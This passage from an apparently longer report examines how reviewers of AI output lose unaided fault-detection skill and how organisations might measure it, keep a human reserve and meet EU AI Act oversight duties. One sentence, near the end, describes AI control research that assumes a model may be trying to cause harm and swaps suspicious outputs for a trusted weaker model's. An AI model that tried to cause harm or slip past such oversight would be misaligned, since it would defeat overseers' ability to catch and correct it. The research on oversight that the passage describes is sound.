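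Evaluators may remember the stored outputs used as anchors, discuss them with colleagues or consult an AI that saw them in training. Suppose accuracy on unfamiliar items falls from 80% to 65%, but evaluators recognise 30% of the anchors and get all of those right. Measured accuracy falls only to 75.5%, which hides most of the loss. For this reason, computerised exams limit how often each question appears, as Peh and colleagues explain. A developer could also keep some anchors unused for years and compare results on those with results on familiar ones.

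Anchors also become outdated. A correct answer about who holds an office becomes wrong after an election, and good code becomes poor when a library changes. Evaluators could also still catch an old model's crude mistakes while missing the subtler ones that current models make, in which case steady results on old anchors would be misleading. Replacing anchors gradually would help if the same evaluators judged both the outgoing and incoming sets during an overlap. But each replacement adds some error, and after many of them the link to the original standard becomes weak.

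### Planted faults

Testers can use past work as anchors, but they can also plant new faults. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how exam organisations mix responses that experts have already scored into raters' ordinary work, and retrain or dismiss raters who disagree with the experts too often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar check for people who oversee AI agents, in which those who miss faults would be given a break, a different task or retraining. Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers of AI-written research with planted faults, such as a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test or test data that has leaked into the training set.

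These tests measure how well people find the faults that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer could catch every planted sign error and still miss a new kind of fault. Reviewers can also learn what planted faults look like, or warn each other about them, and so improve on the test without getting better at their work.

Collecting enough cases can be slow. If 1% of changes contain a planted fault and an engineer reviews 20 changes a day, the engineer needs 500 working days to review 100 planted faults. Raising the share to 5% cuts this to 100 days, but people who encounter faults that often may look harder than usual. The organisation also has to remove any planted faults that reviewers miss, so that none end up in the finished product.

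### Records of reviewers' behaviour

Review times and override rates are easier to collect because software can log them. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't grow as an agent's work becomes more complex. They would also track whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time and ask for more information when the stakes rise. Kasneci and Kasneci would also measure how often reviewers escalate a case and whether their overrides were right.

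All of these signs have innocent explanations. Reviewers get faster with practice, and a better agent needs fewer overrides. The signs are also easy to game. Reviewers can meet a target for review time by leaving a page open, and a target for overrides by rejecting sound work.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers who expected this would have good reason to hide fatigue, which would make the records less useful for safety. Behavioural records seem best suited to deciding when to run a proper test, and are a poor substitute for one.

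### A study that could establish cause

Even excellent repeated tests can show only that evaluators have changed, not whether an AI tool caused the change. To test for causation, Gan and Gan propose a staggered rollout, known as a stepped-wedge design, in which every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. Researchers test everyone before the rollout begins and again at intervals, always without the tool and on comparable cases.

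Suppose 40 teams receive the tool in four groups, six months apart. After 18 months, the first group has used it the whole time and the last is about to start. If unaided d′ has fallen further in the first group, ordinary ageing, changes in the work or harder test cases are unlikely to be the reason, since they affected both groups. This is the advantage over a before-and-after comparison like the Polish colonoscopy study. The analysis still has to adjust for the date, because more teams have the tool as time goes on, so anything else that changed over the same months could look like the tool's effect.

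Gan and Gan would also record how much people practise and how much they rely on the tool, and randomly give some teams extra training. If the training prevented a decline, lost practice would be a more likely cause than a general loss of motivation.

In the example, nobody works without the tool after 18 months, so this design can't measure longer effects against people who never used the tool. Teams still waiting for it may use other AI tools. The unaided tests are also practice, so they might preserve the skill they are supposed to measure. Researchers could check this by testing some people only at the start and the end. Because the study compares changes between groups, it needs at least twice as many cases per test as a simple before-and-after comparison.

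Gan and Gan (September 2026) list how unaided detection changes over the long run as something researchers still have to measure. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study is one of the closest examples of such measurement from an AI developer. It returned to the same pool of raters but did not report individuals' scores over time. It is unclear whether any other developer or outside evaluator has published repeated unaided tests of its own reviewers.

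A company that has kept dated labels and the outputs they were given to could start measuring drift without waiting years. It could ask its current evaluators to judge a sample of the oldest items again, without AI help, and weight the results to match the original mix of items. If the early evaluators also worked without AI, a large difference between the old and new labels would be good evidence of drift, but it wouldn't show the cause.

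## Keeping enough human checking ability

A test may show that reviewers catch half of all faults without their automated checker. Whether that is enough depends on which faults the organisation needs them to catch and how long they would have to work without help.

### How large a reserve to hold

Many plans for a failed checker rely on training people once the problem appears. Training takes time, and the decisions made in the meantime depend on whatever skill people already have. Gan and Gan work out how much they need. Suppose the organisation's target requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Reviewers then have to cover four decisions without it. If they start at exactly 1, they are down to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the last three. To have a skill of 1 left for the fourth decision,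 they need to start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372.$$

More generally, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training first helps after *L* periods, people need to start with *q*<sup>−(*L*−1)</sup> times the required skill. This multiple grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to help, it would be 3.2.

Skill is measured here in units of d′ squared, so the effect on detection is smaller than the effect on skill. If the target is to catch 50% of faults while rejecting 5% of sound work, reviewers who only just meet it when the checker fails would catch about 41% by the fourth decision. To stay at 50% or above, they would have to start at about 60%.

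The calculation can overstate the need. Checking without the tool is itself practice, which might slow the loss of skill, and people already in training might qualify in time. The length of each failure also matters. A tool that is down one day in five is unavailable for about as much of the year as one that is down for ten weeks, but reviewers would hardly lose any skill in a day. On the other hand, staff turnover adds to the loss, because experienced people take their skill with them when they leave. Gan and Gan chose the 10% and the four periods for illustration, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

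It would also have to measure the right skill. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide, rose by only 31.9%, so the number of papers per chair went from 11.6 to 14.1. Someone counting only reviewers would have concluded that capacity had grown faster than submissions.

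### Lowest average loss or a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that wants the lowest average cost may sensibly keep less skill than one that has promised to catch a certain share of faults whenever the checker fails. Suppose training costs $50,000 a year and would prevent $1 million of damage if the checker failed. If the checker fails one year in ten, the training prevents an average of $100,000 of damage a year and is worth buying. If it fails one year in fifty, the average falls to $20,000, and an organisation that minimises average cost will drop the training, even though a failure would still cause $1 million of damage. The organisation that made the promise has to pay for the training in both cases.

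In Gan and Gan's simulation, guaranteeing 50% detection adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors, though that organisation's total is still lower than the other two's. For an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors, the same guarantee would cost nearly twice as much, because it gains less from preventing them. Outsiders would have more reason to want a rule requiring the guarantee, but the organisation would also have more reason to resist it.

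With a minimum level of human checking ability, nobody has to estimate how often a rare failure will happen. The minimum also protects against an attacker who waits for an outage after a long quiet spell, when reviewers are at their weakest. An attacker could still try many times, or plant a kind of fault that nobody had trained to find.

Meeting a strict target for unaided checking would take much more skill than the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps: 3.4 times as much to catch 90% of faults and 6.3 times as much to catch 99%.

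### Rules that already require practice

US law sets a minimum amount of practice for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots, Gan and Gan report. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, which is 56 to 60 hours, or a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every year, all operators also take an operating test and rehearse specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

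These rules count activity that may not preserve the skill in question. A pilot can make three landings while a flight computer does the navigating, and navigation is closer than landing to the mental skills that had faded most in Casner's study. In 2016, government auditors found that the American aviation regulator could not readily tell how often pilots flew manually and had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it.

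Gan and Gan suggest that organisations model their rules for reviewers on the reactor rules. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take a regular unaided test, and return under supervision after falling below the minimum. Hours spent reviewing with the tool on would not count towards the minimum. A software company can't take the number of hours from the reactor rule, so Gan and Gan would set it by whether people still reach the detection target.

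### Practice, rotation and simulation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that AI overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This makes sense if skills fade through disuse, but they propose these practices without testing them. It is unclear how much practice a reviewer of AI-written code would need.

The colonoscopy studies are a partial test of rotation, and their results conflict. Doctors in both Poland and Japan used AI for some patients and not for others, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Alternating may help little if people have stopped searching actively and treat the days without AI as an interruption.

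The extra time needed for unaided practice is easier to estimate. If a review takes 15 minutes with the checker and 30 without it, doing one review in ten unaided adds 10% to the total time. The organisation can run the checker after each unaided review, so the practice need not let more faults through. Reviewers then find out what they missed. Several of the gains in the shorter trials occurred where people received feedback on their own attempts.

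Breaks cost less but only help with fatigue, which explained only a small part of what people missed in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

Simulation lets people rehearse faults that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. That result is about learning skills and may not apply to maintaining them. Gan and Gan also warn that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in real work. A software team could replay its old incidents, but reviewers who practise only on those may not be ready for new kinds of fault.

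### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer, for example by recording their own decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by Gan and Gan, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

The size of the benefit depends on what happens after people disagree with the AI. In Berger and colleagues' method, a second person breaks ties. This was about 4.5 points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. An organisation that mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes would probably do better to have someone investigate each disagreement than to settle it by a vote.

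Deciding first also gives up much of the time the AI would have saved, because the person does the whole job. It stops people from copying the AI's answer, but may not stop their standards from moving towards the AI's over time. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before they saw the network's answer, and they still picked up its bias.

### Feedback on how people use AI

A tool can also leave every kind of help available and show people how their choices affect their practice. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 704 UK adults in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. During practice, the assistant offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked.

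After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. Others earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

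| Group | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback cut the odds of asking for an answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). People who got feedback scored about five or six percentage points higher on the test than people who had AI but no feedback. Maier and colleagues had predicted the direction of both effects and used one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. Offering points had no detectable effect on either outcome, although people who could earn them used the assistant less.

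The feedback groups did about as well as people who had never had AI. They were no better at predicting their own scores, so the messages may have worked by reminding people to try rather than by improving their self-knowledge. The test came straight after the practice, and doing fractions is very different from reviewing an expert's code. The result is promising for a cheap intervention, but I would not expect an organisation to rely on it alone.

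AI access alone did no detectable harm in this experiment. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer put people off, since fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever asked. If they are right, a small inconvenience could prevent much of the overreliance on AI. Tools that never give answers go further, but Maier and colleagues cite evidence that this can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the tool. Users can also get around the restriction if they have another chatbot.

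Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a developer who chose features by user ratings could remove the ones that reduce it. The dislike may depend on the design, because participants who got feedback in Maier and colleagues' experiment reported less mental effort than those who got points.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

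Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Most code review and preference labelling probably fall outside this category.

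These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a wider duty, so organisations that previously had to ensure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate now have to take measures to support that literacy.

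The Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent. Gan and Gan point out that it also does not specify how to verify their competence for periods when an automated component is down. A regulator could read "necessary competence" as current competence, not competence at appointment. But without a required test or a minimum amount of practice, a deployer could point to a training certificate from years earlier. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

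Official guidance has not yet filled the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, deal with which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties themselves to later guidelines. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. The July regulation lists Articles 14 and 26 among the subjects the Commission's guidelines must cover, but none covering them appear to have been published by early December 2026.

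A draft European standard on human oversight may help sooner. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, came out in August and was open for comment until 7 October. It has a section on automation bias and human factors, and another on measures deployers carry out.

### Alternatives to human skill

A second automated checker can replace much of the human reserve. In Gan and Gan's model, catching 90% of faults without any automated checker takes 8.31 units of human skill. A backup as good as their intermediate checker would reduce that to about 2.1, and a somewhat better one to zero. These reductions assume the backup keeps working when the main checker fails, and that its evidence is independent of the reviewers'. Two checkers that run on the same cloud service could go down together, and a reviewer and an AI model that rely on the same faulty reference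 document will make the same mistake.

Reviewers can also reject more work while the checker is down. If the organisation with the intermediate checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, its reviewers catch 78.9% of faults instead of 50%. In a batch of 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, they would catch about 29 more faults but delay 135 more sound changes, or nearly five for each extra fault caught. A bank might accept those delays for a week, but a small start-up might not.

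The simplest alternative is to pause work until the checker returns. A company that can postpone a routine software release this way may need no human reserve, but it can't postpone an urgent security fix so easily. Researchers in AI control design safeguards on the assumption that a model may be trying to cause harm. As a compromise, they sometimes replace a capable model's output, when it looks suspicious, with the output of a weaker model that they trust more.

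These alternatives depend on someone realising that the checker has failed. A checker that keeps reporting "no problems" after the work has moved beyond what it can assess will not prompt anyone to pause or switch to a backup. Regular tests can reveal the failure, and so can a reviewer who knows the work well enough to find the lack of reported problems odd.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Some checking skills are not worth preserving. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that cognitive offloading often saves time and mental effort. Reviewers who spend time preserving an old skill also have less time to learn how current models go wrong. If a program can check a property perfectly, or the work can always wait, people may have little reason to practise checking it by hand.

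Lin and colleagues argue that overseers need to keep their understanding of a task but not the ability to do all of it manually. They should be able to find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning when the system fails, and recognise when to stop. For example, a programmer could forget a language's exact syntax but would still need to reason about how a program might fail and what its design is meant to achieve.

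This is a sensible distinction, but the two kinds of skill may be hard to separate. Bainbridge argued that people come to understand a process by acting on it. If she was right, programmers who never write code may gradually lose the understanding that Lin and colleagues want them to keep.

To decide whether people need to keep a checking skill, an organisation could start with a fault it must not miss. If a second checker or a pause would reliably stop that fault from doing harm, people don't need to keep the skill for that purpose. Otherwise, the organisation could randomly assign some reviewers to practise the skill, for example by writing code without AI every week, and later test all reviewers on the same kinds of planted faults with the checker off. If both groups caught the same share, the practice would be hard to justify. If practice raised detection from 50% to 60%, the organisation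 could weigh the extra catches against the cost of the practice hours. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 390 independent judgments of faulty work in each group.

How long a skill takes to relearn also matters. People can stop practicing a skill they could relearn in an afternoon, even if it is occasionally essential. But a skill that takes a year to rebuild needs a reserve of people who still have it if a failure could come without warning.

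The test should include people who never learned the skill. Experienced reviewers may do well without current practice because they still use what they learned before AI took over the work. If newcomers miss faults that those reviewers catch, the organisation would have to keep teaching the skill to new staff, even if its present staff could safely stop practising it.
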